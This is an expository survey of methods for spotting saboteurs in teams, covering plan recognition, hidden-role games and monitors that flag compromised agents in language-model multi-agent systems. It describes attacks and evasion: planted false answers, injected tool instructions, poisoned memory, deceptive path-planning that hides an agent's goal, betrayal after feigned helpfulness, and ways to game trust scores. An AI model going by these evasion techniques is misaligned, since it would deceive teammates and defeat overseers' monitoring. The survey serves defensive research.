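A disagreement isn't evidence of hostility by itself, but the monitoring system can look for its cause. It infers that a pilot still flying the route doesn't believe it has reached the waypoint, while a pilot who has just landed to wait there believes it has. This contradiction explains the incident without any hostile goal, and the team can resolve it by telling the first pilot its location. The explanation was wrong whenever the system had picked the wrong plan for a teammate, even when it had correctly detected a disagreement.

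### Weighing suspicions by the damage

A recognizer that reports only the most likely goal will rarely report sabotage, because sabotage is rare. In *Incorporating Observer Biases in Keyhole Plan Recognition (Efficiently!)*, Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka (2007) instead multiply each explanation's probability by the harm the observer would suffer if it were true.

In one simulation, an airport passenger stops and bends down, and the observer can't see whether the passenger is picking up a bag or putting one down. The recognizer assigns a probability of 60% to picking up and 40% to putting down. Putting a bag down has a cost of 10, because the passenger may leave it there, and picking one up has a cost of 0. The expected cost is therefore 4 for putting down and 0 for picking up, so the recognizer ranks putting down first even though it is less likely.

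The penalties can also add up over time. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka simulated 100 drivers who zigzagged between lanes and 100 who drove straight. Each lane change carried a penalty of 10, and the recognizer had a 10% chance of misidentifying a car's lane. With an alarm threshold of 50, it caught all the dangerous drivers and wrongly flagged 1% of the safe ones. They chose the threshold using these same 200 drivers, so the recognizer would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

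For the weak forager, suppose that successful sabotage would lose the team 100 points and that sending someone to check would lose it 5. A 7.5% chance of sabotage means an expected loss of 7.5 points, so the check is worthwhile even though the forager is probably innocent. But if sabotage would lose the team 1,000 points, any probability above 0.5% would justify a check. The prior is already 1%, so the team would have to check every member before anyone had done anything. An earlier recognizer for simulated air combat always assumed the most dangerous explanation, regardless of its probability. This caused enough trouble that its designers had to add rules to limit this behavior.

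### Hidden-role games

Researchers can't easily measure how well an observer infers hostile goals in a real team, because they seldom know which members are hostile. In hidden-role games such as Mafia, Werewolf and Avalon, some players secretly work against the rest, and the true roles are on record. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) introduces DeepRole, a program that plays five-player Avalon.

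Three players belong to the resistance and two are spies, who know each other. In each round, the players vote on which two or three of them to send on a mission. Each player sent then secretly chooses whether the mission succeeds or fails. Resistance members must choose success, but the mission fails if even one spy chooses failure. Everyone learns how many chose failure but not who. The resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed ones. One resistance member, Merlin, knows all the roles, but the spies can still win at the end if one of them, the Assassin, correctly guesses who Merlin is.

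There are ten possible pairs of spies, three possible Merlins and two possible Assassins for each pair, which makes 60 assignments of roles. DeepRole keeps a probability for each one and updates it as the game goes on:

b(ρ | h) ∝ b(ρ) × C(ρ, h) × ∏ᵢ πᵢ(h, ρ).

Here ρ is an assignment of roles, h is the public history, and b(ρ) is the starting probability of 1/60. πᵢ is the probability that player i would have acted as it did under ρ, according to the strategy DeepRole has calculated for that player's role. C is 0 if ρ is logically impossible given h, and 1 otherwise.

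Suppose players A and B go on the first mission and it fails. At least one of them must be a spy, which rules out the three spy pairs that include neither and leaves 42 assignments. If we ignore the votes, the probability of being a spy rises from 40% to 57% for A and B and falls to 29% for each of the others. The product of the πᵢ terms can't capture this deduction because each term covers a single player. If A and B were both loyal, each would have chosen success, so the product doesn't rule out that possibility even though the mission failed. In a contest between versions of the program, the one without the deduction was the weakest, though it also lacked another improvement.

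DeepRole learned only by playing against itself, and Serrino and colleagues then had it play people on a website for Avalon enthusiasts. In games with four humans, the fifth player won 60.0% of the time if it was DeepRole and 48.1% if it was another human. When the fifth player was on the resistance, the side that has to find the spies, DeepRole won 51.4% of games and humans won 40.3%. DeepRole's figure comes from only 37 games, with a standard error of 8.2 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The evidence is stronger for games with four copies of DeepRole, where a fifth copy on the resistance won 34.4% of 4,500 games and humans in the same seat won 25.6% of 856.

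A player can identify both spies and still lose if the Assassin guesses Merlin, so winning is not a direct measure of detection. Serrino and colleagues also tracked DeepRole's beliefs about who the spies were. In games with four humans where three missions succeeded, those beliefs quickly settled on the true spies. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had not identified them.

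DeepRole neither read nor sent chat messages, although human players spend much of the game accusing one another and defending themselves. *CSP4SDG* (2025) also uses chat. With help from a language model, it turns remarks such as "X is evil" into formal claims and scores each possible assignment of roles by how well it fits them. A flat assertion multiplies an assignment's score, while a hint of suspicion or a vote against a proposed team only adds to it. The data include 21 games of Avalon and 44 of Mafia with full dialogue, plus logs of 12,699 other Avalon games. The researchers labeled the dialogue games by whether a player on the good side had lied about their role. Loyal players do this for tactical reasons, such as protecting Merlin, so an observer can't treat every lie as a sign of hostility.

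Avalon gives observers advantages that a working team lacks. Everyone knows there are exactly two spies, so a player who clears three people has identified both. Everyone also knows that a loyal player can't cause a mission to fail under the rules, whereas a team of robots might fail a task without any of them being at fault.

The certainty that spies are present matters even more, because it means each Avalon player starts with a 40% chance of being one. If the weak forager had started at 40% instead of 1%, the same step would have raised the probability of sabotage to 84% instead of 7.5%. So even if a program finds spies reliably in Avalon, most of the teammates it accuses could be innocent where sabotage is rare.

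### Teammates that plan to mislead

The most serious objection to goal recognition is that a hostile agent can use the observer's own method to plan actions that hide its goal. Masters and Sardina (2017) show how to do this in *Deceptive Path-Planning*, against an observer that uses Ramírez and Geffner's method to guess an agent's destination. They call a step deceptive if the observer, at that point, considers some other destination at least as likely as the real one.

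They rely on a simplification of the method for paths. Let d(x, y) be the cost of the shortest route from x to y. For an agent that started at s and is now at n, the observer can rank each possible destination g by

d(n, g) − d(s, g),

with lower values more likely. Only the agent's current position matters, not how it got there, so it can work out in advance where it will look innocent.

Suppose the start is a distance a from the real goal and b from a decoy, and the two goals are c apart. On the shortest route between the goals, at a distance r from the real one, the observer finds both equally likely when

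r − a = (c − r) − b, which gives r = (a + c − b)/2.

If the start is 10 steps from each goal and the goals are 8 steps apart, r is 4, so the agent can hide its destination until it is about four steps away. If the goals are only 2 steps apart, it can hide its destination until the last step. A helpful goal and a sabotage goal can easily be that close together. For example, the weak forager could walk toward the corner as if to collect something nearby and reveal its purpose only when it steps into the cell.

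Masters and Sardina tested several strategies on 50 problems using maps from video games, each with three false destinations. They checked the paths at six points before the distance at which deception becomes impossible.

| Strategy | Average path cost | Deceptive halfway | Deceptive at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 40% | 12% |
| Go to the decoy first | 375.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Cheapest path with only deceptive steps | 248.7 | 100% | 100% |

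Completely deceptive paths were only 15% longer than the shortest path. An agent's goal was often unclear even when it wasn't trying to hide it, and 40% of the shortest paths were still deceptive at the halfway point. An observer that waits until the goal is clear will therefore often wait a long time, whether or not the agent is trying to deceive it.

The observer in these tests doesn't expect deception. Masters and Sardina consider this reasonable for a first encounter, but less so if the observer sees the same agent repeatedly. Avrahami-Zilberbrand and Kaminka likewise assume that being watched doesn't change how an agent behaves.

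A warier observer could also consider the hypothesis that the teammate will act helpfully until it is in a position to do harm. This hypothesis predicts the same early actions as honest helping, so the likelihoods are equal and a 1% prior stays at 1% until the teammate does something a helper wouldn't. By weighing the potential damage, the team can still work out where a betrayal would do the most harm, though not who might commit it.

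Honest teammates can make deception harder by choosing actions that reveal their goals early. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) models the observer as a goal recognizer to plan such actions. If every honest forager kept well away from cells it didn't need, a weak forager approaching the corner would stand out several steps sooner. This would lengthen the team's routes, and a saboteur could still copy the clear behavior for as long as it kept helping.

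## Flagging agents from their messages in teams of language models

An observer can assign a probability to each of a forager's few possible actions, but a language-model agent can write anything. Honest agents may give the same answer in entirely different words, and a false answer may differ from a true one by a single word. Most detectors for language-model teams therefore first turn each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The observer is usually a central monitor that reads every message and knows which agents can write to which.

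Errors also spread more easily through text than in teams of robots, because an agent that argues well for a false answer can persuade its partners. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured this in teams that answered multiple-choice questions and then discussed them, where some members were told to argue for a false answer. In teams running DeepSeek-V3 with randomly placed links between agents, 24% of answers were wrong before the discussion, rising to 47% after one round, 70% after two and 76% after three.

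A monitor that starts after three rounds will find honest agents repeating the attackers' claims. Wang and colleagues define attacked agents to include those misled by other agents. This definition is useful for stopping an error from spreading, but not for finding where it started.

### How G-Safeguard works

After each round of discussion, G-Safeguard represents the team as a graph. Each agent is a node, described by an embedding of everything it has written so far. Each link between two agents is an edge, described by a combination of the embeddings of the messages sent along it.

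A graph neural network then updates the description of each agent using those of the agents that write to it. In each layer, agent i's vector hᵢ changes as follows:

hᵢ ← COMB( hᵢ, AGGR{ ψ(hⱼ, eᵢⱼ) } ).

Here j stands for each agent that writes to i, and eᵢⱼ describes the link between them. The function ψ merges a sender's vector with the link's, AGGR pools the results from all senders, and COMB combines the pooled result with i's vector from the previous layer. After two layers, hᵢ also contains information about agents two links away. The network can therefore assess a message in context, for example by how it differs from the messages its sender had just received.

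Finally, the program converts each agent's vector into a probability that the agent is attacked:

pᵢ = σ( f(hᵢ) ),

where f is a learned scoring function and σ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents before the next round.

The network learns from conversations in which every agent is labeled as attacked or honest. If the network gives agent i a probability pᵢ of being attacked, the penalty is −log pᵢ for an attacked agent and −log(1 − pᵢ) for an honest one. A probability of 0.9 therefore brings a penalty of 2.3 if the agent is honest but only 0.1 if it was attacked. Wang and colleagues generated the training conversations with GPT-4o-mini agents and then tested the detector on teams running other models.

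The table shows some of their results for agents linked in a chain, as attack success rates in percent. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GSM8K contains school math problems, and InjecAgent contains malicious instructions hidden in the output of software tools.

| Model | Test | Before discussion | After three rounds | After three rounds with G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | MMLU | 19.6% | 34.5% | 22.0% |
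| GPT-4o | GSM8K | 14.2% | 10.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | InjecAgent | 3.1% | 36.5% | About 3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | InjecAgent | 5.8% | 20.8% | 29.2% |

Attack success here means the share of agents that behave maliciously or give a wrong answer, whatever the reason. On MMLU, GPT-4o-mini agents got 19.6% of answers wrong before anyone could mislead them. The attack added 14.9 percentage points, and G-Safeguard removed 12.5 of them. On GSM8K, attack success among the GPT-4o agents fell during an attack with no defense, presumably because the discussion corrected more mistakes than the attackers caused.

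G-Safeguard worsened results for Claude 3.5 Haiku on InjecAgent in all four network layouts that Wang and colleagues tried, including the chain. They don't explain why. The detector may have blocked messages from honest agents that would have helped others resist, or it may have learned signs of attack specific to GPT-4o-mini.

The detector transferred better to larger teams. Wang and colleagues trained it on teams of eight and applied it unchanged to teams of up to 80. With 65 agents, attack success after three rounds fell from 51% to 12%.

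### Learning only from normal conversations

G-Safeguard needs labeled attacks, which a team may not have, and may not recognize a kind of attack it never saw in training. Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, instead train a detector on conversations without attackers. To give it something to distinguish from normal behavior, they choose some agents at random and distort the embeddings of their messages:

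x̃ = x + α‖x‖ · ε/‖ε‖.

Here x is the original embedding, ‖x‖ is its length, and ε is a random vector. At the paper's setting of α = 0.8, the distortion moves the embedding by 80% of its length in a random direction. Training then draws the normal agents' vectors together and pushes the distorted ones away.

When monitoring a team, BlindGuard combines each agent's embedding with the average of its neighbors' embeddings and the average of the whole team's. A trained network turns the combination into a vector zᵢ, and the agent's suspicion score is

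sᵢ = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where N is the number of agents and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. An agent is suspicious if it resembles its teammates too little.

Suppose a team has five honest agents and three attackers. Agents on the same side have a similarity of 0.9 to one another, and agents on opposite sides have a similarity of 0.2. Each honest agent then scores −0.65 and each attacker −0.475, so the attackers look more suspicious. But if the attackers persuade two honest agents, the scores swap and the three agents still giving the right answer become the outliers, so a detector of this kind has to act before the error reaches a majority.

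Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that a single embedding can hide a few malicious words in an otherwise normal message. Their detector, XG-Guard, embeds both the whole message and each token. It averages the team's embeddings to find the theme of the conversation, then measures how far each agent's messages and tokens are from that theme. The combined score is

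s = s_message + Cov(s_message, s_token) × s_token.

When the two scores tend to rank the agents in opposite orders, their covariance is negative and the formula reverses the token score. For tool attacks on tree-shaped teams, the formula achieved an AUC of 0.996, compared with 0.91 for message scores alone and 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, for a plain average of the two scores.

The token scores also show a human reviewer which words led to a flag. In Pan and colleagues' examples, the detector highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", but it sometimes highlighted punctuation marks too.

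The table gives their AUC figures for GPT-4o-mini agents in a chain. CSQA contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, and PoisonRAG contains false information to plant in an agent's memory.

| Attack | G-Safeguard | BlindGuard | XG-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers, CSQA | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| False answers, MMLU | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| False answers, GSM8K | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
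| Tool instructions, InjecAgent | 1.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned memory, PoisonRAG | 1.00 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned memory, CSQA | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.91 |

Pan and colleagues state that XG-Guard's AUC exceeded 0.9 in every setting, but against false answers on CSQA it was 0.87 with agents connected in a chain and 0.898 in a tree. XG-Guard still comes close to G-Safeguard in most tests without using labeled attacks.

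G-Safeguard's advantage depends on being trained on the kind of attack it has to detect. When Miao and colleagues trained it on false-answer attacks and tested it on poisoned memories, its AUC was between 0.60 and 0.64, depending on the layout. BlindGuard's was between 0.73 and 0.79. This is the best evidence for training on normal conversations, though an AUC of 0.79 would still mean many missed attacks or many false flags.

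Much of BlindGuard's success seems to come from measuring which agents disagree with the rest, rather than from its training. Miao and colleagues also applied the similarity formula directly to the untrained message embeddings. Against poisoned memories on CSQA, this had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.75, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for BlindGuard. Against false answers in randomly linked teams, it did slightly better than BlindGuard, with an AUC of 0.78 compared with 0.75.

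### Checking a message before delivery

All three detectors flag an agent only after it has produced a harmful message. If the agent has also used a tool to send private data to a stranger, flagging it won't recover the data. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how a message would affect the team before its recipient reads it.

SAIGuard describes each agent by its role, memory, tools and past exchanges. It adds the new message to the recipient's description, then uses a graph neural network to predict the state of each agent and of the whole team. Each layer of the network represents one round of discussion. A second network, trained only on clean runs, then tries to reconstruct these states. It should reconstruct familiar states much better than unfamiliar ones, so a large reconstruction error is a reason to raise a flag.

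The thresholds come from the errors in clean runs:

threshold = median + 3 × 1.4826 × MAD,

where MAD is the median distance of the errors from their own median. If five clean runs have errors of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 8, the median is 3, the MAD is 1, and the threshold is about 7.4. Using the mean plus three standard deviations would give about 10.3, because the unusual run raises both. The median-based threshold is more sensitive, but it would also flag the clean run with an error of 8. Unlike a threshold that only a chosen share of healthy episodes exceeds, it doesn't fix the false-positive rate unless the errors follow a bell curve.

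Shi and colleagues base the method on a pilot experiment in which a tool attack changed no single agent's state by more than 3% but changed the team's combined state by 52%. If the combined state is a sum or an average, this can happen only if the agents' normal states nearly cancel out. The 52% may therefore reflect how the states were combined more than how far the attack spread.

Averaged over four network layouts, SAIGuard reduced the success of tool attacks from 54% to 10%, compared with 18% for XG-Guard. The simulation accounts for only a small part of its accuracy. On PoisonRAG, removing it lowered F1 from 0.987 to 0.960. (F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of flags that are correct and R is the true-positive rate.)

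In the same test, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of the harmful messages, and 98.4% of its flags were correct. If three in eight messages were harmful, matching the share of attackers in the experiments, its false-positive rate was about 1%. Even at that rate, most flags would be false where harmful messages are rare.

### When normal conversation changes

A team's normal conversation changes when it takes on a new kind of task or gains a new tool. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvoShield*, propose a detector that keeps updating its picture of normal behavior and of attacks. It updates its picture of normal behavior slowly, so that a brief attack can't redefine what is normal, and its picture of attacks quickly, to keep up with new ones.

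For normal behavior, OpenEvoShield summarizes each round of conversation as a vector z and keeps a running center:

μ_new = (1 − α)μ_old + αz.

With α = 0.01, for example, one unusual round moves the center 1% of the way toward that round. The detector also tracks how normal rounds vary around the center and draws a boundary that contains 95% of past normal rounds. Several classifiers check for known attacks. Their training penalizes changes to the parts of their networks that mattered for recognizing earlier attacks. A separate score identifies attacks that fit no known category.

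The test lasts 100 rounds. The first 30 are stable, the next 40 introduce a new variant of attack every five rounds while normal behavior shifts, and the last 30 contain new categories of attack. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenEvoShield detected most of the previously unseen attacks with a low false-positive rate. But its attack classifiers update by comparing their predictions with the true labels, which a deployed team would have only if someone investigated each round soon afterwards.

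### Reading activations instead of messages

The detector in *When Agents Go Rogue*, called AcMAS, doesn't judge behavior at all. It reads the activations in the last layer of an agent's language model as the model produces the final token of a response. If h is this list of values and μ is the average direction of h in clean runs, the agent's distance from normal is

δ = 1 − cos(h, μ),

and AcMAS flags the agent when δ exceeds about 0.12. The idea is that an attack may disturb the model's internal processing even when the resulting message looks ordinary. AcMAS can also push the activations back toward normal instead of isolating the agent.

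This requires access to the model's internal activations. An operator running open-weight models on its own computers has it, but a customer using a company's online service usually doesn't, and neither does an ordinary teammate. It also requires a separate record of normal activations for each model. The experiments used teams in which every agent ran the same model.

AcMAS does not need a graph of who wrote to whom, which helps in asynchronous teams, where agents work whenever they have a task instead of taking turns in shared rounds. Across five sets of tests, its F1 averaged 0.94 in synchronous teams and 0.93 in asynchronous ones, where individual results ranged from 0.92 to 0.94. The paper reports a lead of 0.55 over earlier methods in asynchronous teams, but it uses the average F1 of G-Safeguard and BlindGuard, 0.38, as the baseline. G-Safeguard alone averaged 0.43, so AcMAS's lead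 over it was about 0.50.

The false-positive rate in asynchronous teams was between 5% and 7%. If that rate applied independently to eight honest agents, each check of the whole team would have a 34% to 44% chance of flagging at least one of them. In synchronous teams answering CSQA questions, G-Safeguard had an AUC of 0.94 but wrongly flagged 20% of honest agents.

AcMAS works much worse when the task changes. With a record of normal activations from 100 CSQA runs, it flagged every honest agent in the InjecAgent tests. Adding 100 clean InjecAgent runs to the record didn't help. Adding 200 lowered the false-positive rate to 16%, and adding 300 lowered it to 7%. The researchers recommend discarding the old record and building a new one from 50 to 100 runs, which is practical if the operator knows the task has changed and can be sure the new runs are clean. The method also relies on some attack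 data, because the researchers chose its threshold using labeled examples of both honest and compromised agents.

### Knowing the number of attackers

BlindGuard's main tests put exactly three attackers in each team, and the detector flags the three agents with the highest scores. Pan and colleagues also flag the top three. Shi and colleagues give the team size in this line of experiments as eight. On a clean team of eight, this rule would flag three innocent agents, a false-positive rate of 37.5%, however good the scores were.

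Miao and colleagues chose a fixed quota partly because some rival detectors give nearly every agent a high score, so a threshold would flag the whole team. The quota hides this serious fault, and AUC can too, because it measures only ranking. Like Murimi's tests of traffic lights, this setup tests identification more than detection.

BlindGuard also works less well when the quota is wrong. In randomly linked teams answering MMLU questions, it reduced attack success from 41% to 27% when it could flag three agents, but only to 34% when it could flag two. Miao and colleagues also tried a fixed threshold, which doesn't require knowing the number of attackers. In star-shaped teams with poisoned memories on CSQA, attack success was 16% with the threshold and 9% with the quota. In some other settings, the threshold did as well as the quota or slightly better.

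BlindGuard was tested on clean teams, but the test measured the accuracy of the team's answers instead of how many innocent agents the detector flagged. Accuracy on one set of questions was 90% without a detector and between 88% and 90% with BlindGuard. This is weak evidence of few false positives, because a team of eight agents that vote on the same easy question can lose three of them and still get it right. A team in which only one agent can search the documents would immediately do worse without that agent. Wang and colleagues report no test on clean teams.

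### Attacks in the tests and attacks in practice

Many of the attackers in these tests are easy to notice. In Wang and colleagues' question-answering tests, attackers are told to insist that a supplied answer is right and give reasons for it. In the math tests, they must contradict their teammates even when those teammates are correct. In one PoisonRAG example, the attacker tries to convince an agent that Groundhog Day falls on March 15 by citing its date in an alternate universe.

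*When Agents Go Rogue* includes subtler attacks. In one, the question is whether hertz measure pitch, and a planted text says that pitch perception involves complex processes and isn't defined solely by frequency. This is close to the truth but nudges the agent toward the wrong answer, "no".

An honest agent that is right when everyone else is wrong may look just like an attacker that keeps defending a minority answer. Miao and colleagues describe a similar problem in responses to a question about the chance that a student will have to hand in homework. Some attackers escaped detection by raising plausible objections, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. Some honest agents were flagged because they calculated the answer in an unusual way or made an extra assumption. None of the main tests measures how often a detector silences an agent that correctly disagrees with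 its team.

Results from different papers are also hard to compare. On PoisonRAG with GPT-4o-mini agents, Miao and colleagues found that attacks succeeded between 2% and 7% of the time against teams using G-Safeguard. Shi and colleagues report 40% for the same detector, dataset and model. They also report a higher attack success rate against undefended teams, 51% compared with 18% to 26%, so the two papers must differ in how they carried out the attacks or counted successes.

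Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and 2025, and it is unclear how far the results apply to newer ones. Greater ability doesn't necessarily make an agent harder to mislead. In randomly linked teams answering MMLU questions, DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest error rate of five models before discussion, but its error rate rose from 4% to 46% after three rounds with attackers present. GPT-4o's rose from 15% to 29%. Newer models may also write differently, which would change what counts as a normal message. Pan and colleagues warn that a company can update a model without telling its customers, which could suddenly make a detector unreliable.

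The tool attacks are very different from real work with tools. In Wang and colleagues' version, the attacker receives a written record of a tool's output, with instructions to find the command hidden in it and pass that command on to the other agents. The team then exchanges messages for three rounds. Agents that write software together might work for hours, edit shared files and run programs. A compromised agent could do its damage in a file while sending polite, accurate messages, so a detector that reads only the messages would have nothing to flag.

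## Trust scores built from repeated dealings

Most of the detectors so far judge a teammate within a single episode or conversation. Agents that work together repeatedly can also keep a trust score, a running estimate of a teammate's reliability that carries over from one job to the next. Even if a compromised agent's messages look harmless, its teammates may keep finding that its code doesn't work.

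### Counting good and bad outcomes

Online markets needed trust scores early, because their buyers and sellers are usually strangers. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, proposed a formula for them that researchers still use, including for language-model agents. After r good outcomes and s bad ones, an agent's expected reliability is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A trust score can be calculated using Bayes' rule. Before any dealings, the observer treats every reliability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which gives a stranger a score of 0.5. Each outcome then updates a beta distribution, a curve showing how likely each possible reliability is, and the score is the mean of that distribution. Seven good outcomes and one bad one give a score of 0.8. A half-satisfactory job can add 0.5 to the counts of both good and bad outcomes, and an important job can add more than 1.

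Suppose an agent behaves well 40 times and then badly 5 times. Its score is 41/47, or 0.87, which still looks trustworthy. To make the score respond faster, Jøsang and Ismail multiply all older outcomes by a forgetting factor each time a new one arrives. The table uses a factor of 0.9.

| | No forgetting | Factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| After 40 good outcomes | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| After 5 bad outcomes | 0.87 | 0.57 |
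| After 16 more good outcomes | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Bad outcomes in a row needed to push the score from its level after 40 good ones to below 0.5 | 41 | 7 |

Forgetting also limits how much trust an agent can earn. With a factor of 0.9, the remembered outcomes never add up to more than 10, so even a perfect record can't score above 11/12, or about 0.92.

Forgetting older dealings makes a trust score respond faster, but it also penalizes honest agents more when they malfunction. Suppose an honest agent succeeds 90% of the time until its sensor breaks and it fails five times in a row. With forgetting, its score typically drops from about 0.83 to 0.53, slightly lower than the hostile agent's 0.57. Without forgetting, and with 100 earlier dealings on record, its score would drop only from 0.89 to 0.85.

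### Reports from other agents

An observer that has rarely worked with a teammate can ask others about it. If everyone reports honestly, the observer can simply add their counts to its own. Jøsang and Ismail discount each report by the reputation of the agent that gave it, called the rater. If the observer has had r₁ good and s₁ bad dealings with the rater, and the rater reports r₂ good and s₂ bad dealings with the teammate, the observer adds

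2r₁r₂ / ( (s₁ + 2)(r₂ + s₂ + 2) + 2r₁ )

to its count of good outcomes. For the bad outcomes, s₂ replaces r₂ in the numerator. A report of eight good dealings and no bad ones counts as 5.1 good outcomes if the rater's own record is 18 good and none bad, as 0.9 if it is three good and three bad, and as nothing if the rater is a stranger.

This discount assumes that an agent that does its own work well also reports honestly on others. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) drops that assumption and judges raters by the accuracy of their past reports. Suppose a rater's report implies that a teammate is 70% reliable. The observer looks up every earlier occasion when this rater's estimate fell between 60% and 80%, and counts how often the agents being rated then did what they had agreed to do. From these counts it calculates ρ, the probability that their true reliability was in that range.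 If they succeeded 14 times out of 20, ρ is about 0.69, but if they succeeded only 4 times, it is close to 0.

The observer then moves the report toward complete ignorance:

adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ(reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted spread = 0.289 + ρ(reported spread − 0.289),

where 0.289 is the standard deviation when every reliability is equally likely. Adjusting the spread protects the observer against inflated counts. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, the existing evidence about an agent gives it a score of 0.66. A false report of about 200 good and 200 bad dealings lowers this to 0.61, and one of about 5,000 of each lowers it to 0.51, so a liar gains by exaggerating. With the adjustment, the larger report counts as only about nine dealings if ρ is 0.5, and about 220 if ρ is 0.9.

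*Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents* (2026) also gives second-hand counts less weight than first-hand ones. Lower weight alone wouldn't stop exaggeration, because a rater could report more dealings to make up for it.

In simulations with 20 raters, half of whom reversed their true estimates, TRAVOS was more accurate than always guessing 0.5, and it improved as the observer learned whom to ignore. When all 20 lied, it was less accurate than guessing 0.5. Learning also takes time. With half the raters lying and only ten past dealings with each, an observer that used their reports was for a while less accurate than one relying only on its own experience. TRAVOS reduces some of this risk by having the observer request reports only when it has too little evidence of its own. TRAVOS also assumes that agents never change, so it has no forgetting factor and would be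 slow to detect the agent that turned hostile after 40 good outcomes.

### Spreading trust through a network

In a large network, most agents have never dealt with one another. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina (2003), in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed a method for file-sharing networks, where some computers, or peers, send fake or damaged files. Let sᵢⱼ be the number of good files peer i has received from peer j, minus the number of bad ones. Peer i's opinion of peer j is

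cᵢⱼ = max(sᵢⱼ, 0) / Σₖ max(sᵢₖ, 0).

Each peer's ratings of the others add up to 1, so it can't give a friend unlimited trust. A peer's trust score is the sum of the ratings it receives, each weighted by the rater's own trust score. This definition is circular, but the network can start with a guess and repeat the calculation until the scores stop changing. In a simulated network of 1,000 peers, that took fewer than ten rounds.

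Peers that vouch only for one another can trap trust. Suppose A and B are honest, and M and N are colluding. A gives all its trust to B. B gives 80% of its trust to A and 20% to M, which once sent it a good file. M and N give all their trust to each other. Trust then flows from B to M but never back, so M and N end up with all of it. To prevent this, Kamvar and colleagues return a share a of the trust to a few peers known to be honest, such as the network's founders:

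t = (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap.

Here t lists the trust scores, C contains the opinions, and p divides the returned share among the pre-trusted peers. With A as the only pre-trusted peer and a = 0.2, the scores change as follows:

| Peer | No pre-trusted peer | A pre-trusted |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.41 |
| B | 0 | 0.33 |
| M and N together | 1 | 0.26 |

In a simulation where 40% of peers colluded and sent only bad files, about 87% of downloads were bad without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Honest peers also sent bad files by mistake 5% of the time. The protection depends on choosing the pre-trusted peers well, because a colluder among them would pass trust to the other colluders.

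### How agents exploit trust scores

An agent that understands the formula can alternate between good and bad conduct. If the forgetting factor is 0.9 and the agent repeats a cycle of five bad dealings followed by 16 good ones, its score moves between 0.53 and 0.85. It misbehaves in almost a quarter of its dealings, yet its score never falls below the 0.5 given to a stranger. Kamvar and colleagues tested a similar strategy with 20 malicious peers in a network of 73. The attack did the most damage when half the malicious peers' files were good. In that case, 28% of all downloads were bad.

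An agent can also build trust through small jobs and use it for one large betrayal. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had earned good ratings by making honest sales and rating each other favorably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Giving valuable deals more weight would make such a fraud harder to prepare, but the score would still drop only after the fraud. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust doesn't address a peer that sends a virus once in every 100 files. After 99 good files and one virus, the beta formula would give this peer a score of 0.98.

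Colluders can also divide the work. In another simulation, some malicious peers sent only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for peers that sent only bad ones. For every 500 good files the group supplied, peers downloaded about 5,000 bad ones from it, compared with about 2,500 when each malicious peer sent both kinds. TRAVOS might catch the vouching peers, because it checks the accuracy of their reports separately from the quality of their work.

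An agent with a bad score may return under a new name. Under the beta formula, newcomers start at 0.5, so any agent scoring below that gains by doing so. EigenTrust starts newcomers at 0, but peers choose a source with no trust 10% of the time to give newcomers a chance to prove themselves. An attacker that creates thousands of identities can take most of these chances from honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making each new peer solve a puzzle that computers can't solve, but this would also exclude honest agents that are computer programs.

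*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives less credit for short records. For high-stakes decisions, it replaces an agent's success rate with the Wilson lower bound, the low end of a 95% confidence interval. An agent with 10 successes out of 10 then scores 0.72, and one with 90 out of 100 scores 0.83. The beta formula ranks them the other way around, at 0.92 and 0.89. The method also keeps a separate score for each field, so trust earned by writing code doesn't carry over to medical advice.

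While an agent is inactive, its score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. This makes sense for an agent whose good record is out of date, but it also lets a bad agent recover by waiting. A score of 0.1 would rise to 0.4 after 60 days of inactivity.

### Whether language models notice who is unreliable

Language models can often work out whom to trust when asked. *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026) tested how often models could pick the most reliable of four peers from a record of past interactions. Most models were right over 90% of the time when the record came from MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions. On GPQA, which has harder science questions, the strongest models stayed above 85%, while two small ones were right 40% to 52.5% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 25% of the time.

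In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five agents negotiated 20 deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the honest agents counted each other agent's good and bad actions, and a program turned the counts into beta scores with a forgetting factor of 0.9. In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 89.5% to 95.4% of assessments.

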